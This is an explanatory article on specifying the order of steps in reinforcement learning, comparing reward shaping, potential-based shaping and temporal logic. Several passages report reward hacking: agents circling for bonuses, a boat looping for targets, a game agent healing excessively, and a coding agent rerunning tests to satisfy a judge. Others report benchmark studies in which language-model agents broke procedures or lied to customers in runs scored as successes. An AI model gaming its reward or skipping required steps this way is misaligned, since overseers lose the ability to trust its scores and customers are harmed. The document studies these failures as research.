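# Specifying the order of steps in reinforcement learning: sub-goal sequences and temporal logic compared with reward shaping

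## Why a required order of steps is hard to put into a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions in an environment, such as a board game, a warehouse or a customer database. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts its behaviour shifts towards actions that bring a larger total reward. The designer therefore specifies the goal by choosing when to give reward and how much.

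A reward works well when the goal is to reach a place or raise a score, but less well when a task counts as done only if certain steps happen in a certain order. For example, a support agent must authenticate a customer before opening the customer's record, and opening the record first is a breach even if authentication follows a moment later. A designer can try to enforce this order by assigning reward values to the steps. The alternative is to write the order down, as a list of sub-goals or a formula in temporal logic (a logic for statements about sequences of events), and derive the training signal from it.

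### States, policies and rewards

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns to each state an action or a probability for each action. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at the start and has to learn about them by acting.

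The agent's aim is to maximize the expected value of the return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now, and one that lies twenty steps ahead about 0.12, so the agent has a reason to take short routes. A policy with the highest possible expected return is optimal.

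A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current step, meaning the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Standard learning methods rely on this. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, regardless of how the agent reached s. The entry estimates the return if the agent takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

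### Coffee for the office

For example, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid of rooms in which an agent can step north, south, east or west. The agent picks up coffee on one kind of square and hands over whatever it is carrying on the office square. Some squares hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The agent should earn a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and delivering it to the office without ever stepping on a decoration.

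Suppose the state is simply the agent's square. A reward can then express the rule about decorations, because stepping on one is visible in a single step, and the designer can end the run there or penalize the agent. The rule that coffee must come before the office is harder to express because it depends on earlier steps. Two runs may enter the office through the same door with the same last move, one after a visit to the coffee machine and one without. Their last steps have the same s, a and s′, yet the first run should get a reward of 1 and the second 0. If the environment still gives the correct rewards, using information the agent cannot observe, Q-learning raises a single table entry after one kind of arrival and lowers it after the other. The entry drifts towards an average, and the agent at the door cannot tell from the table whether it should have gone for coffee first.

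An agent can learn the wrong behavior when its model leaves out past events that the reward depends on. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should make coffee only when someone has asked for it. If the robot's model leaves out past requests, it may learn never to make coffee or to make it all the time, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making it.

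### There and back

A reward on states and actions cannot express some required orders of steps, whatever numbers it uses. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on training agents from logical statements, gives the example of a task in which an agent must go from a state s to a state t and then return to s. A step towards t is progress on the way out but a mistake on the way back, even when the agent takes it from the same state. Because the reward depends only on the current state and action, it must give that step the same value both times.

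A corridor of three squares, s, m and t, with m in the middle, makes the argument exact. The agent starts in s and must reach t, then return to s. A policy that assigns one action to each square has to pick a direction for m. If it picks "towards t", the agent reaches t but turns round at m on the way back and never returns to s, and if it picks "towards s", the agent never reaches t. Every such policy therefore fails the task, but in any finite MDP with discounting, some policy of this kind is optimal. So whatever rewards the designer assigns to the squares and moves, some policy that fails the task earns at least as much as any that completes it.

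Letting the agent choose its direction at random at m does not solve the problem. The agent will eventually reach t and return, but this policy can be optimal only if both directions at m are equally good, in which case the two failing policies are also optimal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a more general result of this type in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. If a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, then for some tasks no Markovian reward makes exactly those policies optimal. In their clearest example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must use a different action in each state. Two policies do this. A reward that makes both optimal must make the two actions equally good in each state, so the two policies that use the same action in both states become optimal too. Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

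These constructions are small and don't show how often the problem arises in practical tasks. To test how rare the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also gave an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a matching reward or determines that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later went beyond counterexamples and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for three particular classes of task.

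### What memory changes

All of these results assume a fixed set of states. If the agent in the corridor carries one extra bit that records whether it has been to t, there are six states instead of three. The middle square with the bit off is now a different state from the middle square with the bit on, so a policy can go one way in the first and the other way in the second. A reward of 1 for entering s with the bit on is Markovian. One bit for "has coffee" fixes the office task in the same way. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that, in their own method, the reward may be non-Markovian over the map but still Markovian over the map and the memory together, provided that the agent uses both to choose an action.

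For a given state description, a reward defined over states and actions cannot capture a task that depends on history the state leaves out, a limitation often described in the literature, most recently in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026). Numerical rewards can still express such tasks if the state is extended. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that, pathological cases aside, the reward can always be made Markovian by adding information to the state. Adding the whole history is impractical because with four actions there are more than a trillion different action sequences of length twenty, so the agent would hardly ever see the same history twice. Adding too little brings back the confusion at the office door. A designer who works by hand has to find the right few bits for each task and update them correctly at every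 step. If the order is stated formally, an algorithm can do this instead by using an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how far the task has got.

### What is wanted and what helps the agent learn

With memory, a reward can express the required order, but someone still has to choose the reward values. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that writing a reward by hand combines two problems. Task specification is about what the agent should accomplish, while reward shaping is about which intermediate rewards will help it learn to do so. The case for formal specifications rests largely on this distinction.

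Their example is a warehouse robot that should carry boxes to a target location without hitting anything. To write a reward for this goal, the designer must decide when to give rewards during the task, how large the collision penalty should be relative to the delivery reward, and how finely to reward progress. The goal doesn't specify any of these. For example, if a delivery earns 10, a collision subtracts 1 and γ is 0.95, a ten-step route with a collision at step five has a return of about 5.5, while a collision-free route of twenty steps has a return of about 3.8. The optimal robot therefore takes the route with the collision. The designer may have chosen γ to make learning stable and the penalty to keep early exploration from stalling, but together those choices make the robot accept a collision for a faster delivery, even though the goal was to avoid collisions.

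A specification keeps the task separate from any reward shaping. For the warehouse, Jothimurugan and colleagues write "eventually g and always not o", where g is true at the target and o is true at an obstacle. Each run either satisfies this statement or does not, and the agent's objective is the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of its policy satisfies the statement. The designer can then add shaping, such as a reward that grows as the robot gets closer to the target. If the shaping turns out badly, the designer can replace it and still measure the next agent against the same statement.

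The idea that reward does two jobs is older than the tutorial. Abel and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Sorg and describe the second job as laying "bread crumbs" for the learner, though their own theorems concern only the first. Even when the two jobs are separated, some method still has to guide the learner, because an agent that is told only at the end of a run whether it satisfied the specification may need an enormous number of runs before it succeeds once. Longer required sequences make this worse.

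### Steps that the reward does not secure

An agent optimizes the reward as written, which is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. If the reward is 1 for any arrival at the office, the optimal policy walks straight there without the coffee, because the detour would only delay the reward, and an algorithm that learns this policy has worked correctly. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the robotics literature by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), lists this kind of failure, known as reward hacking, among the reasons why rewards alone do not make learned robot policies trustworthy. They add that rewards offer no formal and concise way to define tasks that extend over time.

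Steps that matter only for their order are especially hard to reward, since they often leave no trace in the final state. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) describes an agent that must collect key A before key B and then go to a door. An agent that collects the keys in the wrong order ends up at the same door with the same two keys. Similarly, a customer's refund looks the same in the database whether or not anyone checked the identity of the person requesting it.

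Something similar already appears in tests of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs of three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service that mainly scores the outcome. GPT-5, which was both the judge and one of the three models tested, judged that between 27 and 78% of the runs counted as successes contained some violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, earned a perfect score on a successor benchmark, and found at least one broken procedural rule in 48 of them.

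Both figures include violations other than steps done out of order. Many of the violations that Cao and colleagues counted were false statements to the customer, and a common one in *Willful Disobedience* was a breach of format, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. These are also test scores, and the studies did not train agents on them. But a developer who used such a score as the reward would give the same reward to a run that skips authorization as to one that includes it.

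### Where the ideas came from

The tools for stating an order precisely came from outside RL. Philosophers developed temporal logic in the late 1950s to reason about time in natural language, according to *Amir Pnueli* (Harel and Vardi, 2012), a memorial of the computer scientist who brought it into computing. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) considered programs such as operating systems, which are not supposed to halt and so have no final output by which to define their correctness. He proposed defining it by properties over time, either that something holds throughout every execution or that one event always eventually leads to another, as when a system grants every request it receives. He also described an ordering requirement, that a user who asks for a resource first should get it before one who asks later, but set it aside as more complex than the cases he treated.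 Linear temporal logic (LTL), the form now common in this field, can express this requirement with the operator "until".

Singh (1992), in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, studied tasks composed of simpler ones to be performed "in the order listed". A simulated robot in a room of eight by eight squares had to visit some of three marked locations, A, B and C, in a given sequence by the shortest path. The robot received a reward of −0.05 for every move and 1 for completing the whole sequence, but nothing for completing the stages in between. Such a task is not Markovian over the squares alone, so Singh added one bit per location to the state, set on the first visit.

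A hand-made memory can also easily leave out the order of steps, as Singh's bits do. They record which places the robot has visited but not in what sequence, so a robot that goes to B, then A, then C arrives at C with the same bits as one that goes to A, then B, then C. Singh's general definition allows rewards at the intermediate goals, which can favour the listed order. But a reward given only at the end and based on those bits is the same for both runs.

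*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) attaches rewards to formulas of a temporal logic that looks back over the past. It gives an algorithm that builds an equivalent MDP with an ordinary Markovian reward, so nobody has to design the extra states by hand. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), gives a typical formula, which rewards the agent for achieving a condition within k steps of a command. The 1996 algorithm lists every state explicitly, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem. The follow-up avoids this listing by adding variables that track the truth of parts of the formula from one step to the next. Both methods are for planning, where the transition probabilities are known in advance, whereas an RL agent has to learn from experience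 in the enlarged state space.

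## Rewarding the steps with numbers: bonuses, penalties and shaping

A designer who wants the steps done in a certain order can start by rewarding them. If the agent skips the coffee, the designer adds a bonus for reaching the coffee machine, then increases the bonus if the agent still skips it. A short calculation shows that this fails in the office task, however large or small the bonus is.

### A bonus for reaching the coffee machine

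Suppose an agent that heads straight for the office enters it at step 5, while one that fetches coffee first reaches the coffee machine at step 10 and the office at step 15. Steps are numbered from 0, as in the formula for the return, so a reward at step k is multiplied by γᵏ, and γ is 0.95. Entering the office earns 1 and ends the run, with or without coffee. The agent also earns a bonus b each time it enters the coffee machine's square, which it can do every second step by stepping off and back on.

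The agent can skip the coffee, fetch it once and deliver it, or circle at the machine for ever. The returns are:

- skip: γ⁵ ≈ 0.774
- deliver: bγ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ ≈ 0.599b + 0.463
- circle: bγ¹⁰(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = bγ¹⁰/(1 − γ²) ≈ 6.14b

| Bonus b | Skip | Deliver | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.774 | 0.493 | 0.307 |
| 0.10 | 0.774 | 0.523 | 0.614 |
| 0.20 | 0.774 | 0.583 | 1.228 |
| 0.60 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 3.685 |

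The best run skips the coffee when the bonus b is below about 0.126 and circles when b is higher. Delivering becomes worth more than skipping only at b ≈ 0.519, when circling is already worth about 3.18.

No bonus in between works either. For an agent that has just reached the coffee square, going to the office is worth γ⁵ ≈ 0.774, and staying to collect the bonus repeatedly is worth bγ²/(1 − γ²) ≈ 9.26b. Collecting a few bonuses before delivering is never best, because if a second visit is worth making, so is every later one. The agent therefore leaves only if b is below about 0.084, but the detour is worthwhile only if b is above 0.519.

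These comparisons are between whole runs, so an agent with perfect memory would behave the same way. The reward causes the problem because it is the same for the tenth visit as for the first.

Two fixes are possible, and both require a record of what the agent has already done. The designer can give the bonus only once, in which case any b above 0.519 works, because after the first visit the agent can earn further reward only at the office. Alternatively, the designer can subtract a penalty p when the agent enters the office without coffee. Skipping the coffee is then worth (1 − p) × 0.774, which falls below 0.463 once p exceeds about 0.40.

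But both thresholds depend on the map. If the machine is ten steps further away, so that the agent reaches it at step 20 and the office at step 25, the bonus has to exceed 1.38 and the penalty 0.64. A bonus of 0.6 or a penalty of 0.5 that worked on the first map would not stop the agent from skipping the coffee on the second. A penalty of 1 or more is safe on any map where delivery is possible, because arriving without coffee then earns nothing, which makes the order part of the task.

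### The bicycle, the boat and a badge

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, quotes their account of the first experiments. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

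Klassen illustrates the problem with a line of states that has the goal at its right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To encourage the agent to move toward the goal, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step right. A step right followed by a step back then gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that repeats this long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

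The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), published by OpenAI, describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This is a slight simplification, because OpenAI did not add the targets to speed up learning. It used the game's own score and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The effect is still the same as with the coffee bonus, because the agent can repeatedly earn points from targets on the way to the finish without getting there.

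Agents trained to play the role-playing game *Pokémon Red* have both skipped steps and repeated rewarded actions. In the game, the player trains creatures and has to win a series of badges. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave agents shaping rewards for healing their creatures, gaining levels and completing story events. One agent exploited the healing reward by healing excessively. Removing the reward didn't solve the problem, because the agent then explored unproductively. Agents also often moved on to the next city without winning the badge in Cerulean City, and the paper suggests stronger feedback for such critical events.

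A player can win a badge only once, so a larger reward for it would not encourage circling, but the reward would still have to be large enough to outweigh the delay. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that training on the same game often ends in loops of actions, aimless wandering or endless use of the menus, even with heavy reward shaping. Their remedy includes a redesigned reward and a layer of software around the game that detects loops and repeated inputs.

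### Gates and penalties

Developers who train language-model agents on long tasks are also tempted to reward individual steps. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, gives the example of a model that is rewarded for each field it fills in on a web form. The model learns to fill in fields over and over and never submits the form. The guide advises gating the intermediate rewards, so that they count only when the agent also reaches the real goal.

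*OpenReward* (2025) tested such a gate while training a model to judge long answers, with tools for gathering evidence before it decides. Tool use earned a reward only if the final judgment was correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgment, and too little when only the judgment was rewarded.

In the office example, a gate reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the agent receives its bonuses only on entering the office, so that a run with k visits to the coffee machine earns 1 + kb at step 13 + 2k. An agent that circles forever now earns nothing. But with b = 1 the best run visits the machine nine times before going to the office, and with b = 0.05 the best run still skips the coffee. To get exactly one visit, the designer has to cap rewarded visits at one and set b above about 0.67.

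Penalties are harder to exploit because there is nothing to collect. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a language model helps judge whether a coding agent has followed a good procedure, such as repeatedly trying to fix an error and testing again. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. *Lean4AgenticRL* therefore added a second signal that checks each tool call for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. It gives −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and it largely prevented the most common tricks. Such a penalty discourages bad steps but gives the agent no reason to take good ones. In the office example, penalizing the agent for repeated visits to the machine would stop it from circling, but it would start skipping steps again.

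### Potential-based shaping

Paying a bonus once or capping it works for one task at a time. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, looked for a general rule about which added rewards leave the best policies as they were. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. On every step from s to s′ the agent receives, in addition to the base reward,

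F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

They proved that, for any function Φ, a policy is optimal with this addition exactly when it is optimal without it. Conversely, they proved that any other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. In their analysis, well-known failures of shaping come from added rewards that do not have this form.

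The proof takes a few lines. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives it for runs that end. Let a run pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and let rᵢ be the base reward at step i. The return with shaping is the sum, for i from 0 to n − 1, of

γⁱ [rᵢ + γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)].

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears in this sum twice. Φ(s₁), for example, appears with the factor +γ at step 0, when the agent arrives in s₁, and with the factor −γ at step 1, when it leaves. All such pairs cancel (a sum that collapses in this way is called telescoping), which leaves

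return with shaping = base return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every run from the same start, so it cannot affect the choice between policies, but γⁿΦ(sₙ) can affect it because the agent's actions determine where and when the run ends. In an endless run, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches 0 as n grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a run that ends, the designer has to remove the term by setting the potential of the final state to 0. Shaping then shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

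Grześ gives an example in which breaking this condition makes the agent prefer the wrong ending. From a state with potential 0, the agent can end the run with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10, or with no reward in a state with potential 1,000. With shaping, the returns are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward for any γ above 10/99. The condition matters in practice because any time limit that stops a run creates a final state in this sense.

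Setting Φ to b on the coffee square and 0 everywhere else turns the coffee bonus into a potential. The agent then gets γb for stepping onto the square and −b for stepping off one step later. Discounted to the time of arrival, that −b is worth −γb, so each visit nets zero and circling earns nothing, for any b.

Potential-based shaping does not stop the agent from skipping the coffee. With a potential of 0 at the office, the direct route is worth 0.774 − Φ(s₀) and the route by the coffee machine 0.463 − Φ(s₀), so skipping stays ahead by about 0.31 under any such potential. This follows from the theorem that potential-based shaping preserves the optimum of the base reward, which in the example never required coffee. Shaping therefore cannot repair an incorrect reward, for the same reason that it cannot spoil a correct one.

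Giving the office a strongly negative potential, which violates the condition for final states, does not solve this, because the best run then never enters the office. With Φ = −2 at the office, the route with coffee scores −0.42 and the direct route −0.70, but only because entering the office now carries a penalty of 0.9 and the longer route delays it.

Shaping of this kind can still speed up learning a great deal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose table of Q-values starts with the potentials added. So a potential is a first guess at how good each state is, which experience then corrects. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, but a rough one may be enough.

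In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, as Klassen presents it, an agent crosses a grid and has to pick up four numbered flags in sequence before going to the goal, with a penalty of 1 per step. The state includes the flags picked up so far. The potential estimates the remaining penalty from the number m of sub-goals already achieved, as −t(5 − m − 0.5)/5, where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. This potential cut the learning time, but the order came from including the flags in the state and from a task that finishes only after the agent has picked them up in sequence. Otherwise, the same potential would have steered the agent towards the goal without the flags.

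### Potentials from sub-goals, language models and priorities

Good potentials are hard to write by hand, so later researchers have looked for ways to derive them from something people find easier to state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) derives the potential from an ordered list of sub-goals. The potential, Φ(h) = η·c(h), depends on the history h of the run, where c(h) counts the sub-goals achieved so far and η is a number that the designer chooses. With η = 1 and γ = 0.95, the agent gains 0.95 when it reaches the first sub-goal, then loses only 0.05 per step until it reaches the next. With a simpler potential that is high in sub-goal states and low in all others, the agent loses the bonus on the next step, and this worked poorly in their experiments.

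Okudo and Yamada got the lists by asking people without special expertise to name sub-goals for two navigation tasks and a task in which a robot picks up and places an object. Agents shaped with these potentials learned faster than agents with no shaping, random sub-goals or the naive potential. They also proved that letting the potential depend on history preserves the optimal policies. Shaping therefore only encourages the agent to follow the order of the list. If a shortcut past the second sub-goal earns a higher base return, a fully trained agent takes it.

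Their proof sums over an endless run, so a run that ends needs the condition that Grześ gives. Suppose the list for the office task contains only "coffee" and the designer leaves the count in place when the agent enters the office. The run with coffee then gains γ¹⁶η ≈ 0.44η, and the run without gains nothing. For η above about 0.71, the agent fetches the coffee and delivers it, because the leftover potential is an extra reward for arriving with coffee. This reward changes the task, so the theorem no longer applies.

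Large language models can now also write the sub-goals. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to break a robot task into stages such as "move to object" and "grasp object". GPT-4o also wrote two short programs, one that identifies the robot's stage from the current state and one that turns the state into a measure of progress, Φ(s). At each step the agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a fixed bonus if s′ meets the condition for success. Its input also includes a numerical encoding of the current stage's description. On two simulated tasks, picking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, agents trained this way succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%.

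Here too the reward only encourages the order of the stages, since the success bonus depends on the final condition and the rest is a potential. The program reads the stage from the current state alone, which avoids calling the language model at every step. This suits robot arms, where the physical state usually shows what has already happened. For example, if a peg is in the gripper, the robot has grasped it. But the program can't detect that a step such as checking a customer's identity has happened unless something in the state records it.

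Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, build a potential from requirements ranked by importance: safety first, then the target, then comfort. In their main example, a car on a track must never hit a wall, must complete a lap, and should as far as possible stay near the centre line, keep within a range of speeds and steer smoothly. Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1 in the current state. The potential is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the scores of all the more important requirements. With only one comfort requirement, a car that is clear of the walls, has covered 60% of the lap and scores 0.5 for comfort has a potential of 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If it touches a wall, the potential is 0, because the safety score is 0 and all the other scores are multiplied by it.

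This order ranks the requirements by importance, not by time. Safety ranks above the target because completing a lap does not justify a collision, and both requirements apply during the same stretch of driving. The language for stating requirements covers conditions that must always hold, conditions the agent must reach, and conditions it should meet as often as possible. It cannot express "coffee before office", and it allows only one target.

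The levels of importance also differ in how strictly the method enforces them. A collision ends the run, so a car that crashes before completing the lap doesn't get the reward for it. Comfort appears only in the potential, so the method only encourages it. Berducci and colleagues state that the potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged for runs without discounting. For runs that end, this again requires a final potential of 0. Under the formula, the final potential is 0 after a crash and at least 2 after a completed lap. Unless the designer removes this difference, it acts as an additional reward for safe completion. To compare their method with other rewards, the researchers used a separate score based on the requirements, with 1 for safety, ½ for the target and up to ¼ for comfort. A run that scores at least 1.5 has satisfied both safety and target, regardless of its return in training.

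### What no Markovian reward can capture

Some orders can't be specified even if the designer replaces the coffee bonus with a different reward for every square and every move. Suppose an environment has a single state and two actions, x and y, each run lasts two steps, and the task is to do x and then y. Let X and Y be the rewards for the two actions. For the run xy to earn more than xx, X + γY must exceed X + γX, so Y must be greater than X. For xy to earn more than yy, X + γY must exceed Y + γY, so X must be greater than Y. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, whatever the value of γ.

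This is a small case of a result by Abel and colleagues, which covers sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, and rankings of runs of a fixed length. For some tasks, no reward works even if the designer can also choose γ. They explain that a reward makes the values of policies that behave alike depend on each other, so it cannot place two nearly identical policies at opposite ends of a ranking. In their experiments with random tasks, fewer tasks had a matching reward when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

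They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, even when the states and actions are the same. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will run in may therefore find that no reward fits every possibility. By contrast, a statement such as "coffee before office" gives the same test of whether a run was correct on every map, although the agent's best policy changes with the map.

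*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* later extended the question to tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the designer cares about risk as well as the average, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent is able to do as well as what it does. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Markovian rewards have clear limits, but so do the alternatives. LTL and reward machines (which give rewards according to the state of an automaton) can each express a task that the other cannot. The most expressive options are probably too hard to optimize in general.

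A logical formula cannot always replace a reward. In an environment without chance, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state produces exactly one run, and a formula is either true or false of that run. The formula can therefore sort such policies into only two groups, while a reward can rank a delivery in 15 steps above one in 20, and one in 20 above one in 30. If speed, cost or comfort matter by degrees, the designer needs numbers for them, even if a formula specifies the order of the steps.

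*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive than LTL, which seems to contradict the comparison by Subramani and colleagues. The conclusions differ mainly because the two works compare different things. The 2026 work considers which sequences of events an objective can describe, and LTL has the advantage because it covers endless sequences. Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of policies, where the many different numbers a reward machine can assign give it an advantage.

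The comparison by Subramani and colleagues covers only policies that choose an action from the current state, as standard Q-learning does, so it does not establish what an agent can do once its state includes a memory.

### When a plain reward is enough

Defenders of numerical rewards can reply that most of these limits disappear once the state includes a memory. In the two-step example, one bit that records whether the agent has done x is enough. The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing y when the bit is on, which ends the run, and nothing for anything else. In the office, giving the reward of 1 only when the "has coffee" bit is on makes the value of delivering 0.463 and the value of both skipping and circling 0. Any positive number would work in place of 1, and the same reward works on every map where delivery is possible.

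The reply is largely right for tasks that end. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that reward machines can express the same objectives as regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in sequences. Reward machines can therefore specify any order of steps that can be checked with finite memory. Tasks that never end raise a separate problem with discounting.

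Sometimes the state already records which steps are done, as when an agent that has to collect key A before key B can see which keys it is carrying. A designer might give a reward of 2 for A and 1 for B, expecting discounting to make the agent collect the higher-reward key first. With a discount factor of 0.95, this works if both keys are five steps from the start and five steps apart, because collecting A first is worth 2.15 and collecting B first is worth 1.97. But if A is five steps from the start and B is on the way, two steps from the start, the agent does better by picking up B in passing, which is worth 2.45, than by collecting A first and coming back for B, which is worth 2.21.

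The designer can avoid the calculation by ending the run without reward whenever the agent picks up B while not carrying A. This rule is Markovian because both facts are visible in a single step. A similar rule may work in customer service. If the software sets a flag once a customer has authenticated, and the agent's state includes that flag, the designer can end the run with a penalty whenever the agent tries to open the record while the flag is off.

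A plain reward is also enough when the environment imposes the order. A robot cannot lift a peg that it has not grasped, and an agent cannot pass a locked door without the key, so each must complete the earlier steps to earn a reward for the final result. When the order is only advice about how to reach the goal quickly, a potential built from a list of sub-goals suits the designer's purpose, because the agent remains free to find a better route.

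In the remaining cases, the agent could take the steps in the wrong order, the order matters for its own sake, and the state does not record it. The designer then has to add memory. For a procedure with a dozen steps, some optional and some that the agent must repeat for each new customer, that memory already amounts to a state machine. An algorithm can also compute the potentials from a state machine.

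## Writing the order down as a specification

A designer can also state the order in a formal language and let software build the state machine. The statement has to be more exact than ordinary English. "Authenticate the customer before opening the record" does not specify whether the agent must open the record at all, or whether a run is acceptable if the agent opens the record too early, then authenticates the customer and opens it again. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has a different formula for each interpretation.

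### The operators of temporal logic

An LTL formula is a statement about a trace, the record of events in one run. At each step, every named event, such as "coffee" or "office", is either true or false. A detector that the designer supplies, the labelling function, decides which. Formulas combine events with the signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with operators about time:

| Operator | True at a step if | Example |
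|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at the following step | G(pressed → X lit): whenever the agent presses the switch, the lamp is on one step later |
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later step | G ¬decoration: the agent never steps on a decoration |
| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step | F office: the agent reaches the office |
| p U q (until) | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | closed U scanned: the box stays closed until the robot scans it, and the robot does scan it |
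| p W q (weak until) | p U q is true, or p is true from now on | closed W scanned: the box stays closed unless the robot scans it, which may never happen |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step, so an event without an operator concerns only that step. For example, a run satisfies the formula "coffee" only if the agent is at the coffee machine when the run begins.

Two of the operators are enough to define the rest. For a finite trace with steps 0 to n:

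- X φ is true at step i if i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i to j − 1.

Then F φ means "true U φ", G φ means ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. This logic is LTLf, the version of LTL for runs that end. LTL has the same operators but covers endless runs, which have no last step n.

Some formulas mean different things in LTL and LTLf. In LTL, G F charging means that a robot keeps returning to its charger forever, and F G charging means that it eventually stays there forever. On a finite trace, both mean only that the robot is charging at the last step. The next operator X also behaves differently in LTLf, because X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is. LTLf therefore has a weak next, ¬X ¬φ, which is true at the last step and equivalent to X φ at every other step.

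### Four readings of "a before b"

Let a stand for authenticating the customer and b for opening the record, with at most one of them at each step. Four formulas are all plausible translations of "a before b":

- Sequence, F(a ∧ F b): at some point the agent does a, and later it does b.
- Precedence, ¬b W a: the agent does not do b unless it has already done a.
- Ordered completion, (¬b U a) ∧ F b: the agent does not do b until it has done a, and it does both.
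- Response, G(a → F b): whenever the agent does a, it does b later.

Five short traces show how much they differ:

| Trace | Sequence | Precedence | Ordered completion | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| b, a, b | yes | no | no | yes |
| neither | no | yes | no | yes |
| a only | no | yes | no | no |
| b only | no | no | no | yes |

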